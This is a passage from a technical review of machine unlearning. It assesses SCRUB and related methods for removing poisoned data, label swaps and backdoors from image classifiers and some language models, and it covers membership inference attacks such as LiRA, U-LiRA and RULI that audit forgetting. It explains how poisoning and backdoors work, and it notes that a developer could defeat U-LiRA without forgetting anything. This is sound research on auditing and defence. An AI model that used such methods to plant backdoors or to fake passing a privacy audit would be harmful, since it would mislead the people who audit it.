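Selective synaptic dampening, which avoids training on the retain set, can do better. It shrinks the weights that are unusually important to the forget set, and it removed the backdoor when the developer had found only 10% of the poisoned images. But it did nothing about the label swap, and in the CIFAR-10 backdoor test it lowered accuracy on images without the trigger by 8.9 points.

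SCRUB succeeded in one backdoor test where the developer had found only some of the poisoned data. The network had to classify scans of lymph nodes as containing cancer or not. With only two classes, moving away from the wrong answer means moving towards the right one, whereas with ten classes, a max-step can move the network towards any of nine other labels, only one of which is correct. In the lymph node test, SCRUB improved clearly even when the developer had found a smaller share of the poison, so hidden poison doesn't always undo the forgetting.

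The damage from undiscovered data also depends on what the bad examples have in common. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Eleni Triantafillou of the original SCRUB paper, compared three kinds of corruption: random wrong labels, a swap between two classes and a backdoor. Random errors share no pattern, so an undiscovered one does little harm beyond its own image. Backdoor images all share the trigger, so a few undiscovered ones are enough to restore the backdoor.

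They corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in each case and let the developer find between 10% and 100% of them, in ten steps. The table gives averages over all three kinds of corruption and all ten steps, for a ResNet-9:

| Method | Corrupted images assigned to their true class | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% |
| Retraining | 53.6% | 90.5% |
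| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

The first column is a stricter measure than the forget error because the network must give the right answer, not just stop giving the wrong one. It also covers the corrupted images that the developer never found. SCRUB preserved accuracy best but raised accuracy on the corrupted images by only about 12 points. Gradient ascent, which SCRUB was supposed to improve on, repaired far more of them on average, presumably because it never trains on the contaminated retain set. These averages are weak evidence of how SCRUB performs when the developer knows all the bad data, the case it was designed for.

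REM adds new neurons to the network to absorb the corruption, then discards them after training. It first makes the old neurons forget the known bad images, without using the retain set. It then trains on all the data to restore accuracy, while sending the known bad images through a shared path in the new neurons. This path learns the corruption, including much of what the old neurons would otherwise learn from the undiscovered bad images.

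### Poisoned images with correct labels

SCRUB pushes a model away from its original predictions on the forget set, which can be unhelpful even when the set is complete. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight methods the full list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. In their image experiments, the attacker changed the pixels but not the labels.

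In a targeted attack, the attacker might want the network to misclassify one particular test image as a truck. The attacker slightly alters training images of trucks, keeping their correct labels, so that learning to recognise them also makes the network more likely to classify the target as a truck. A high forget error would mean that the network had stopped recognising trucks, which is a new fault, and it might still misclassify the target. SCRUB failed to remove this attack from a ResNet-18. The attack works on only about 30% of the targets, so the test provides no evidence about the others.

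An indiscriminate attack aims to lower accuracy on all test images. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB "completely fails" against it, but their own figures show a substantial repair. The table gives the test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten passes over the data, a tenth of the original training:

| Poisoned images | Before forgetting | SCRUB | Further training on the retain set | Retrained |
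|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 81.67% | 85.48% | 87.71% | 89.24% |
| 1,000 | 77.20% | 85.45% | 87.57% | 89.24% |
| 1,250 | 69.62% | 84.15% | 86.69% | 89.24% |

SCRUB recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy with 1,250 poisoned images and half with 750. Further training on the retain set alone did better every time, so the max-steps probably did not help and may have done harm. In the hardest case, SCRUB had already reached 82.67% after two passes, which suggests that a larger budget would not have closed the gap. Better settings might have helped, since Pawelczyk and colleagues searched over learning rates but list only one combination of SCRUB's loss weights.

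Their third attack does no visible harm and serves only as a test of forgetting. They added random noise $\xi$ to some training images, kept a record of it, and later checked whether the network still depended on it. For each image they computed the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the pixels of the clean version, and then

$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

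where $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the network had never trained on the noise, $I$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A shift in the mean shows that a trace remains. All eight methods left a trace in the ResNet-18, even though most of them did well against a standard membership inference attack that used the loss. SCRUB weakened the trace somewhat in GPT-2, an older language model that they had trained to classify film reviews.

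Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures and tested both on linear models. Removing poisoned images requires a larger change to the weights than removing clean ones, and gradients on clean images barely move the weights in the direction required. The second reason explains why further training on the retain set can't remove a targeted attack. It explains SCRUB's failure less well, because SCRUB also computes gradients on the poisoned images. But those gradients push the network away from correct labels, which doesn't necessarily reverse the poison's effect.

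*MUBox* (2025) compares forgetting methods on flipped labels and backdoors, and reports that their success varies considerably with the type of poisoning and its setting.

### Checking inputs outside the forget set

The listed examples may also cover only part of what the developer wants to remove. In *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to make a network forget people in general by giving it only images of boys and girls to forget. After gradient ascent or further training on the remaining data, the network still recognised many of the other people. They found that forgetting spreads mainly to images that the network represents in a similar way, and that it spread further when the network had learned a single category for all people. SCRUB's max-step resembles gradient ascent, so it probably has the same limit. This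 matters for biases, which usually extend well beyond the listed photographs.

When Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of only a few images between two classes, accuracy on unseen images of those classes hardly fell. But after forgetting, the networks still gave wrong answers for the mislabelled training images. Good accuracy on new images is therefore not enough, and Goel and colleagues recommend checking the forget error too.

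SCRUB's settings are hard to choose in this case because the developer often doesn't know the correct labels and so can't measure the repair directly. Goel and colleagues scored each setting by averaging the validation accuracy and the share of listed images whose predicted class had changed. For wrong labels that the original model had learned, this share is practically the same as the forget error. In the All-CNN experiment with 4,000 swapped labels, this share would have been almost the same for SCRUB, EU-k and NegGrad+, and only the validation accuracy would have shown the damage NegGrad+ did.

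Neither half of the score shows whether a backdoor has survived, because ordinary validation images don't contain the trigger and the listed images may have changed class for other reasons. A developer who has identified the trigger can add it to clean validation images and count how often the network still gives the attacker's label.

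## Stronger attacks, 2023 to 2026: one decision rule per example

SCRUB+R is designed to give the forget set the right average error. The attacks described so far measure little more than averages, because they apply the same threshold to every image even though some images are much harder than others. A network usually has a low loss on a typical photograph of a dog, whether or not that photograph was in its training data. If the dog is half hidden behind a sofa, the loss is high unless the network has memorised that picture. A loss of 0.5 would be suspiciously high for the typical photograph and suspiciously low for the hidden dog. A per-example attack works out which losses are normal for each image separately.

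### How LiRA works

Carlini and colleagues published the best-known per-example attack in 2022. They called it LiRA, short for likelihood ratio attack. To find out whether a network trained on a particular image, the attacker takes these steps:

1. Train many shadow models with the same training algorithm, some on data that include the image and some on data that don't.
2. Run the image through every shadow model and record the probability $p$ that each one gives to the correct class.
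3. Rescale each probability to $\phi(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, called the logit.
4. Fit one Gaussian (a bell curve) to the values from the models that trained on the image and another to the values from the models that didn't.
5. Calculate the same value for the network under attack and check which of the two curves is higher at that point.

The rescaling spreads out probabilities that would otherwise cluster just below one. For example, the logits of 0.99 and 0.999 are 4.6 and 6.9. The rescaling also makes the distribution of values closer to Gaussian.

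The ratio of the two heights is the likelihood ratio. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if the attacker knows the true distributions, no test catches more members at the same rate of false alarms than a threshold on this ratio. LiRA only approximates that test because it uses a limited sample of shadow models, reduces each network's output to a single number per image, and assumes that these numbers follow a Gaussian.

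A network that has forgotten an image belongs to neither of LiRA's two groups, since it trained on the image and then changed. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore replaced the first group with shadow models that trained on the image and then forgot it through the same forgetting algorithm. Hayes and colleagues later developed this version under the name U-LiRA. If $\mu_f$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the mean and variance of the logits under models that forgot the image, and $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u^2$ those under models that never saw it, the ratio is

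$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_f, \sigma_f^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_u, \sigma_u^2)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the Gaussian at the value $\phi$ from the network under attack. The attacker calls the image forgotten if $\Lambda$ is above 1. Dividing the first height by the sum of both gives a membership probability, which would be 1/2 for every image if forgetting were perfect.

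### A worked example

Suppose that SCRUB goes too far on the typical photograph and not far enough on the hidden dog, so that the shadow models give these averages:

| Image | Mean logit, never seen | Mean logit, forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | 3 | 1 |
| Hidden dog | 1 | 3 |

Suppose all four variances are 1 and the network under attack gives both images the same probability, 0.80, which is a logit of 1.39. For the typical dog, the "forgotten" curve has a height of 0.370 at that logit and the "never seen" curve has a height of 0.108. The ratio is 3.4 and the membership probability is 0.77, so the attacker calls the image forgotten. For the hidden dog, the two heights are swapped, which makes the ratio 0.29 and the membership probability 0.23, so the attacker calls the image unseen.

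With equal variances, the dividing line is halfway between the two means, at a logit of 2 or a probability of 0.88. The attacker judges the typical dog forgotten if its logit is below this line, and the hidden dog forgotten if its logit is above it. Each judgment is right 84% of the time.

Across the two images, half of the forgotten values are around 1 and half are around 3, and the same is true of the unseen values. An attacker who has to use one rule for both images would therefore be right only 50% of the time. The averages are also equal, so a stopping rule that compares them would not detect the problem either.

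Matching the average logit for every image would not be enough to defeat an attacker. Suppose an image's logit has a mean of 2 both among models that never saw the image and among models that forgot it, but a variance of 1 in the first group and 4 in the second. An attacker who calls the image forgotten whenever its logit is more than 1.36 away from 2 is right 66% of the time.

### The 2023 test

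Kurmanji and colleagues trained 256 shadow models, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. They then used every forgetting method to make each model forget many different sets of 200 dog images. For each dog image in the dataset, they selected 256 models that had forgotten it and 256 that had never trained on it.

The paper reports 10,000 forget sets per shadow model, which would mean running every method 2.56 million times. Hayes and colleagues used 40 per model, or 10,240 in all, in a very similar experiment, so 10,000 may be the rounded total. That total would have been enough, because about 410 runs of each method would forget any given dog. Half of the shadow models train on that dog, and each forget set contains about 8% of the dogs in the training data, so about 4% of the runs would forget it.

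Kurmanji and colleagues attacked five target models for each method, with different random seeds and forget sets. They plotted the share of forgotten images the attacker caught (the true positive rate) against the share of unseen images the attacker wrongly called forgotten (the false positive rate). An attacker can reduce false alarms by calling an image forgotten only when the ratio is far above 1. Carlini and colleagues had argued for judging attacks mainly by their performance with very few false alarms. An attacker who can identify ten people with near certainty is a greater threat than one who is slightly better than guessing about everybody.

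SCRUB+R gave the strongest protection in this region and had the best area under the curve, which summarises the whole plot. NegGrad+ also did well. CF-k mostly left the images as exposed as before, and EU-k helped only a little and not reliably.

These results are for the filtered version of SCRUB+R, which doesn't rewind but discards runs that miss the target by more than ten percentage points. A developer could do the same by rerunning SCRUB until one run passes, though this would take more compute. Rewinding can miss the target by more than ten points, so the results don't show how well a rewound network would resist the attack.

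The original models were also unusually easy to attack. Kurmanji and colleagues turned off data augmentation, the common practice of randomly shifting or flipping images during training, to stay consistent with earlier research on forgetting. Without it, a network overfits, memorising its training images more and doing worse on new ones. A forgetting method can then look impressive by removing a leak that would hardly exist in a better-trained network. Kurmanji and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for tests on more realistic networks.

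### A larger test in 2024

Hayes and colleagues examined the question in more detail. Two of these critics, Jamie Hayes and Eleni Triantafillou, had helped invent SCRUB.

Hayes and colleagues again trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images without data augmentation. These networks reached only 73% accuracy on the test set. They then ran every forgetting method on each network 40 separate times, each time with a different set of 200 dog images to forget, which produced 10,240 networks per method. Half served as shadow models and half as targets. After removing failed runs, they still had at least 128 shadow models for each dog image in each of three conditions: forgotten, retained and never seen.

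For comparison, they ran the population attack from the SCRUB paper, which did best of the population attacks they tried. One advantage it has over U-LiRA is that the attacker can learn from the network under attack, whereas U-LiRA has to transfer its rules from other networks.

Before any forgetting, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After SCRUB, the population attack was right less than 55% of the time, but U-LiRA's advantage over random guessing was two to three times as large. The population attack alone would have made the images look safer than they were. SPARSITY, which trains further on the retain set while pushing many weights towards zero, gave a similar result.

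By these figures, U-LiRA's accuracy against SCRUB was below 65%. SCRUB therefore cut the attacker's advantage over guessing by roughly half or more, from at least 28 percentage points to less than 15. This is an improvement, but far less protection than the weaker attack suggested.

Hayes and colleagues kept a SCRUB run only if its accuracy on the forget set was similar to its accuracy on unseen dogs, which is the condition that SCRUB+R tries to meet. U-LiRA could still pick out individual images in these networks, so a wrong average error doesn't explain the remaining leak. Poor settings are also an unlikely explanation, since the grid for SCRUB had 2,016 possible combinations.

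### Which images became easier to identify

Hayes and colleagues also followed each of the 5,000 dog images. For each image, they took 100 target models that had forgotten it and compared its average membership probability before and after forgetting. The probability fell for most images, but every method raised it for some, making those images easier to identify. SCRUB and SPARSITY reduced the probability for the largest number of images, while CF-k changed it little for most.

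This is a serious objection to using SCRUB for deletion requests. A person who asks a company to delete a photograph wants that photograph protected, and better protection for other people's photographs doesn't help them. If the request makes the photograph easier to identify, they would have been safer not asking. Hayes and colleagues question whether a method that consistently harms a small group should count as successful. They attribute much of the problem to images being forgotten at different speeds. They also find that forgetting can expose images in the retain set.

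The results were similar when SCRUB had to forget 200 cars or 200 trucks instead of dogs. The membership probability fell overall, but some images still had values far above 1/2.

An attacker may not know whether an image is retained, forgotten or unseen. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) criticises U-LiRA for simulating only the forgotten and unseen images. That is true of the main experiments, but Hayes and colleagues also tested a version with a third curve for retained images. The attacker had to choose among the three groups, and its accuracy didn't fall. Nearly all the mistakes were still between forgotten and unseen images.

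The weaker attack was misleading for language models too. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary question-and-answer pairs and 300 invented ones. The invented pairs contained random characters, made-up private facts such as a person's salary, or false answers. They tried to make the model forget one type of invented pair at a time, using gradient ascent or further training on the remaining data. They left out SCRUB because it was not designed for generating text. In the experiments with further training, U-LiRA was right at least 80% of the time at every stage, except when the model was forgetting the random characters.

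### How much the attacker has to know

U-LiRA assumes that the attacker knows the training and forgetting algorithms, has data similar to the company's, and can train hundreds of networks. The attacker also needs the image in question and access to the network's probabilities, not only its final answer. Hayes and colleagues admit that these assumptions may be unrealistic in most settings.

They give two reasons for using the strong attacker. First, privacy depends on the worst case, so a test should come as close as it can to the best possible attack. Second, developers of forgetting methods rarely specify which attackers their method should withstand, so there is no basis for testing against a weaker one.

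The second argument seems fair as a criticism of the methods, but it doesn't make the strong attacker any more likely. The objection hardly matters for a company checking its own network, since the company has the data, the algorithms and the full list of forgotten images. U-LiRA is therefore more useful for auditing a network than for predicting what outsiders will manage to do. The population attack is no more realistic in this respect, because an outsider would not have a list of forgotten images to learn from.

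Computing time is a bigger obstacle to such audits. At the speed that Kurmanji and colleagues measured for forgetting 100 CIFAR-10 images, running SCRUB 10,240 times would take about as long as 1,400 retrainings, on top of the 256 original trainings. No company would do this for each deletion request. At most, a company could test a method once and assume that the results carry over to later requests.

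The population attack takes less compute and is still useful for choosing between methods. Hayes and colleagues found that the methods ranked in a similar order under both attacks, with SCRUB among the best each time. A developer who only wants to know whether SCRUB protects better than CF-k can probably rely on the population attack, but it doesn't show how much information about the forgotten data still leaks.

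### When U-LiRA understates the leak

U-LiRA can also miss leaks because it assumes that the logits follow a Gaussian. Suppose SCRUB leaves an image with a logit close to 0 in half of the runs and close to 4 in the other half. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2. If the logits of networks that never saw the image have the same mean and standard deviation but do follow a Gaussian, the two fitted Gaussians are practically identical and the attack does no better than guessing. Yet a logit of 2 would be a clear sign that the network had never seen the image, since forgetting hardly ever produces that value.

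Kernel density estimation avoids this assumption. It puts a small bump at every observed value and adds up the bumps, so the curve can have any number of peaks. In an artificial example with two peaks, Hayes and colleagues raised the attack's accuracy from about 58% to nearly 80% by replacing the Gaussians with such curves. For a real CIFAR-10 image with a lopsided distribution, the accuracy rose from 50.1%, which would have made the image seem perfectly forgotten, to 55.6%.

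The curves need many shadow models to be accurate, so the Gaussian can be the better choice when there are only a few and it fits the data. But a good U-LiRA result alone is weak evidence of privacy. Hayes and colleagues point out that anyone can convert a network's outputs into the two-peaked form without retraining it, so a developer could defeat the test without making the network forget anything.

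### Later attacks and tests of SCRUB

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, built a successor called RULI, which uses kernel density estimation from the start. It also changes the comparison group, comparing networks that forgot an image with networks that never trained on it but did forget other images. Forgetting some images alters a network's predictions on others, including ones it has never seen. A retrained network has not undergone these changes, so it is a poor guide to how a network that has forgotten other data treats an unseen image.

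They criticise U-LiRA for using retrained networks here. This criticism fits the published pseudocode better than the 2024 experiment, where both groups seem to have come from the 5,120 shadow models that had already gone through forgetting.

RULI also changes which images are forgotten. Most tests forget randomly selected images, most of which are fairly safe from attack even before forgetting. Naderloui and colleagues found images that the network had strongly memorised, mixed them with ordinary ones in the forget set, and attacked only the memorised ones. When the forget set contained only memorised images, well-tuned methods protected them better than expected. The memorised images were harder to protect in the mixed set, which is also more like a real batch of deletion requests.

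The RULI paper reports that population attacks underestimate SCRUB's leak on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). U-LiRA detects more of the leak than those attacks, and RULI detects the most. Against gradient ascent followed by training on the retain set, RULI caught at least 20% of the forgotten images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, an attacker testing 1,000 forgotten and 1,000 unseen images would label 210 as forgotten, 200 of them (95%) correctly. When a language model had to forget seven-word sequences, the share caught rose to as much as 54%.

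In 2026, *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* applied U-LiRA to networks that had forgotten a random tenth of CIFAR-10. Its own method, GSUO, gives confident and less confident images different target probabilities. These were the errors with ResNet-18:

| Model | Forget error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.7% | 19.2% |
| Retrained | 18.8% | 19.4% |
| SCRUB | 10.5% | 21.8% |
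| GSUO | 17.8% | 17.9% |

SCRUB forgot too little here, so, as expected, U-LiRA did better against it than against GSUO. GSUO's forget error was almost equal to its test error and within about one point of the retrained model's forget error. Yet the area under U-LiRA's curve was still 0.749 for GSUO, the lowest of all the approximate methods compared, while random guessing would give 0.5. In about three out of four pairs of one forgotten and one unseen image, the attacker ranked the forgotten image as more likely to be the forgotten one. GSUO, a quite different method from SCRUB, thus also left individual images exposed even though its average error was right.

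Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, reports a more encouraging result for AMUN, an approximate forgetting method. AMUN slightly alters the images to be forgotten so that the network misclassifies them, then trains the network on the altered copies with its wrong answers as labels. After the network had forgotten a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the strong membership inference attacks tested did no better than guessing.

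Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny also points out a weakness in attacks that use only the probability of the correct class. When a network has to forget all dogs, this probability drops to near zero for every dog, and a method can pass the test just by lowering it that far. But a retrained network would still give many dogs a high probability of being cats, because they resemble cats more than ships. An attack on the probabilities of the most similar class exposed every existing method in the comparison, including SCRUB. A new method that imitates the retrained network's probabilities for the remaining classes narrowed the gap to retraining by 46% compared with the best earlier method under this attack, but by only 19% under U-LiRA.

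Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that a failed attack doesn't prove forgetting, because the attack may have been too weak and forgotten images may differ from unseen ones in ways that it doesn't measure. They tested several attacks on retrained networks, where a perfect test would classify every removed image as unseen. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50 and 5% of the data removed, RULI classified only 73% of the removed images as unseen, and LiRA 87%. Counting how many removed images an attack flags is therefore misleading without a control group. Hayes and colleagues avoided this error by always attacking equal numbers of forgotten and unseen images.

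Sun and colleagues propose a measure that needs no shadow models. They treat the network's internal representations of the forgotten images as a mixture of two types, one typical of training images and one typical of unseen images, and estimate the share of the unseen type. Across eight experiments, this share was 62% to 78% for SCRUB and 90% to 94% for retraining. SCRUB scored higher than Fisher forgetting in all eight and higher than further training on the retain set in seven.

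Like the attacks, this measure shows that SCRUB forgets more than simpler methods and less than retraining. But it gives one number for the whole forget set, so it can't identify the people who remain exposed. It also assumes that every forgotten image resembles either a training image or an unseen one. SCRUB can push an image's loss beyond the range of both, which would make the image easy to identify.

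## Why one stopping point does not suit every example: explanations from 2024 to 2026

A network can have the right average error on the deleted images and still differ from a retrained model on every one of them. Suppose the forget set has seven easy images, which retrained models label correctly with probability 0.98, and three hard ones, which they label correctly with probability 0.05. Their expected forget error is 29.9%. If a forgetting method leaves the network with a 0.70 probability of labeling each image correctly, its expected forget error is 30%, and a rule that compares averages would accept it.

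Now let an attacker who knows which images are hard see only whether each prediction is right or wrong. On an easy image, a mistake points to forgetting, because retrained models almost never make one. On a hard image, a correct answer does. If forgotten and unseen cases are equally common, the attacker's accuracy is

$$\text{easy: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0.30 + 0.98) = 64\% \qquad \text{hard: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0.70 + 0.95) = 82.5\%$$

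which comes to about 70% over the ten images. U-LiRA exploits differences of this kind, with the network's confidence as additional evidence.

If the original model labels all ten images correctly, the method should lower the probability of a correct label by only 0.02 for the easy images and by 0.95 for the hard ones. A single stopping point can produce both changes only if the network happens to forget the hard images much faster.

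### Speed and chance

Hayes and colleagues give two reasons why one stopping point rarely suits every example. One is that networks forget different examples at different speeds, which their experiments with a language model show most clearly. They made the model forget by training it further on the remaining data. After two passes, the losses on the invented random strings largely overlapped with those of models that had never seen the strings, and the attack became much less accurate. But the losses kept changing, and by the tenth pass the attack was as accurate as before any forgetting. The model forgot the invented personal facts more slowly, and ten passes weakened the attack on them only slightly. Stopping after two passes would therefore have protected the strings but not the facts.

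The other reason is chance. Hayes and colleagues ran SCRUB repeatedly on the CIFAR-10 dogs, changing only the order of the batches. For each image they produced 100 networks that had forgotten it and 100 that had never trained on it. One image was usually easy to identify as training data, with an average membership probability above 0.9 in the networks that had forgotten it. Yet in 20 of those 100 networks the probability was below 0.6, and in ten of them the attack wrongly classified the image as unseen. Results for many other images also varied widely.

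Retraining also gives slightly different results each time, so an attacker would learn nothing from this variation if both procedures produced the same spread of results. But the variation means one run of SCRUB may hide a photograph and the next may expose it, even if both have the same forget error. SCRUB+R can't detect this difference because it chooses among copies from a single run by their average error.

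### Stopping separately for each example

One remedy is to stop forgetting each example when it reaches its own target. Hayes and colleagues tried this on the 100 random strings, using gradient ascent rather than SCRUB. (One figure caption names further training on the remaining data instead, but the procedure makes sense only for gradient ascent.) They first measured each string's average probability under models that had never seen it. At each step, they included a string in the batch only if the model still assigned it a higher probability than that average. They ended the run when more than half of the strings had dropped out, because otherwise most strings would soon have become so improbable that an attacker could trivially identify them.

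At that point U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time, which was better than with ordinary gradient ascent but far from safe. Many strings had kept getting less probable after dropping out. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to give any random string a high loss, so steps on the remaining strings also affected the ones that had dropped out.

The two-weight classifier used earlier to explain gradient ascent shows how this happens. Suppose the developer wants it to forget the image (1, 1) and image A, (0.5, 1), and A reaches its target first and is removed from the batch. The first image's overlap with itself is 2, and its overlap with A is 1.5. Each further step that lowers the first image's score by 1 therefore also lowers A's score by 0.75.

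The targets came from models trained without the strings, an advantage that a real developer would not have. The method still failed, because gradient ascent can push an example past its target but can't bring it back. SCRUB has the same limitation, since its min-steps restore only the retained images. So dropping images from the max-steps one at a time would probably not be enough, especially when they all belong to one class.

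### Estimating a target for each example

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call the underlying difficulty the "missing targets" problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*. A forgetting method should raise the loss on each example only to its value under a retrained model. The developer doesn't know that value, and different examples reach it at different times.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 demonstrated the problem in SCRUB itself. It tracked individual images during a run and compared the average output of the SCRUB networks with the range of outputs from retrained models. For many images in the forget set, the SCRUB networks' output came close to that of the retrained models and then moved away again as SCRUB continued. This explanation applies fully to SCRUB+R, because each copy is saved too early for some images and too late for others.

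Georgiev and colleagues also question the assumption that only the forgotten examples should change. If the retain set contains an image very similar to a forgotten one, retraining may hardly raise the loss on the forgotten image. Removing an image can also raise the loss on a similar image that stays in the training data. SCRUB works against this second change because its min-steps keep every retained prediction close to the teacher's.

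Their remedy starts from a thought experiment in which the developer already has the retrained model's raw scores, $f_x^{\text{retrained}}$, for each image $x$. The network then trains on the forget set and a sample of the retain set to minimise

$$\bigl\lVert f_x(\theta) - f_x^{\text{retrained}} \bigr\rVert^2$$

where $f_x(\theta)$ stands for its own scores. The loss is zero when the scores match, so training pulls back any image that overshoots. With the true scores, this "oracle matching" came close to retraining with less than 5% of the computation, and images rarely moved away from their targets again.

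To make the method usable, Georgiev and colleagues predict the retrained scores. They train many networks on random halves of the training data and use linear regression to estimate $\beta_i(x)$, the amount that training on image $i$ adds to a score for image $x$. The predicted score is the original model's score minus the contributions of all the deleted images:

$$h(x) = f_x(\theta_0) - \sum_{i \in D_f} \beta_i(x)$$

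Suppose the original model gives a photograph a score of 6 for the correct class. If training on that photograph contributed 2.5 and another deleted picture of the same dog contributed 0.5, the target is 3. A more typical photograph with the same score, to which it contributed only 0.1, would have a target of 5.9. Leaving out the contributions of other deleted images made the predictions noticeably worse when the forget set contained similar images, but made no difference for random sets.

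The complete method, datamodel matching, needs a great deal of computation in advance. The main results used 20,000 networks, although 1,000 also worked well. Georgiev and colleagues leave this computation out of their running times because a developer does it once and can reuse the estimates for later requests. Another estimator needed about a thousandth of the computation and still did better than all the earlier methods, including SCRUB. But they note that even the most efficient estimators need at least about as much computation as training the original model. Datamodel matching also assumes that the effects of images add up linearly, and it needs much more computation when there are many classes. They tested it only on single deletion requests.

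To judge the result, they compared 100 networks that had forgotten the images with 100 retrained ones. For each image, they measured the KL divergence between the two groups' distributions of margins. The margin is how far the correct class's score exceeds the others. Unlike an average error, this comparison would show the mismatch in the ten-image example.

The next table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-9 after forgetting. Each method used the settings that brought its results on the forget set closest to those of retraining. The similar images came from a search for groups of images that affect the network's predictions in the same way, such as dogs facing in one direction.

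| Forget set, CIFAR-10 | SCRUB | Datamodel matching | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random images | 88.3% | 89.9% | 88.5% |
| 100 random images | 88.4% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| 10 similar images | 88.3% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| 100 similar images, first group | 82.0% | 89.9% | 88.5% |
| 100 similar images, second group | 81.6% | 89.9% | 88.4% |

SCRUB lost almost no accuracy on the random sets but more than six points on the larger groups of similar images. A request to delete all photographs of one person is probably closer to those groups than to a random set. With settings chosen to balance forgetting and accuracy, SCRUB would presumably have lost less accuracy and forgotten less. Good settings are hard to find in any case. On the first group of 100, SCRUB gave reasonable results only within a range of learning rates narrower than a factor of ten. The published settings are for SCRUB without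 rewinding.

One of their experiments is more encouraging for rewinding. They fitted a linear model with 400 weights to 100 examples and then tried to forget five of them. Gradient ascent on those five, combined with descent on the rest, first moved the weights quickly towards the retrained ones and then away from them, so a copy saved early in the run could be much better than the last one. Oracle matching doesn't require choosing among saved copies, because with a suitable learning rate each step brings the weights closer to the retrained ones.

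### Memorised examples

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, looked for properties of the examples that explain the difficulty. Three of the inventors of SCRUB took part in the work. One property is memorisation, which they measure with a score that Feldman had introduced. For an image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, it compares models trained with and without that image:

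$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

In the ten-image example, if the original model always labels the images correctly, the easy ones score 0.02 and the hard ones 0.95. The score measures how much a forgetting method has to change the model, and it is high mainly for unusual or mislabelled images.

Zhao and colleagues formed forget sets from the 3,000 images with the lowest scores, the 3,000 closest to 0.5 and the 3,000 with the highest. They rated each method by its "tug-of-war" score,

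$$\text{ToW} = (1 - \Delta_f)(1 - \Delta_r)(1 - \Delta_t)$$

where each $\Delta$ is the gap in accuracy between the method and the retrained model, on the forget, retain and test sets. A perfect match scores 1.

| Forget set | Forget error, retrained | Forget error, SCRUB | ToW, SCRUB | ToW, no forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, least memorised | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, middle | 26.4% | 30.6% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
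| CIFAR-10, most memorised | 76.6% | 55.8% | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100, least memorised | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100, middle | 47.4% | 25.5% | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100, most memorised | 97.4% | 59.1% | 0.59 | 0.03 |

Doing nothing was as good as SCRUB for the least memorised images, but for the most memorised ones SCRUB forgot too little, by 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 38 on CIFAR-100. Its settings had been tuned for the best ToW score, which requires the retrained model's accuracy, a figure that a developer using SCRUB+R would not have.

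These results show that the rewinding rule can set the wrong target error when the deleted images are unusually hard or easy. The reference set normally contains unseen images of the same classes as the forget set. After retraining without the most memorised CIFAR-10 images, the network's test error was 17.0%, while its error on the removed images was 76.6%. Rewinding to a target near 17% would leave most of those images remembered. For the least memorised images, the error after retraining was only 0.3%, so rewinding to a target around 16% would make the network misclassify too many of them. The reference images therefore need to be about as difficult as the deleted ones, as well as from the same classes.

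A real batch of deletion requests will probably include images with different memorisation scores. Zhao and colleagues propose a procedure called RUM, which divides the batch into groups with similar scores and forgets one group at a time. They tested it with four methods, not including SCRUB, on 1,000 images from each of the three levels. On CIFAR-10, RUM raised the ToW score of NegGrad+ from 0.80 to 0.88 and the score of further training on the retain set from 0.85 to 0.94. Dividing the images at random lowered both scores, so the benefit came from grouping similar images rather than from forgetting fewer images at a time.

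The best result, 0.97, came from leaving the least memorised images alone, training further on the retain set to forget the middle group, and using SalUn for the most memorised. SalUn gives the images to be forgotten random labels and changes only the weights that matter most for those images.

Forgetting examples in groups allows several stopping points, but the groups still affect one another. When SalUn forgot the least memorised images first, accuracy on them fell too low, and later steps on the other groups raised it again. SCRUB+R could use a separate reference set for each group, though forgetting a later group might undo the match for an earlier one.

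Computing exact memorisation scores requires training many models. A substitute that needs less computation is the average probability that the network gave the correct label during its original training. As expected, this average ranked images in nearly the opposite order to the exact scores, with a rank correlation of −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100.

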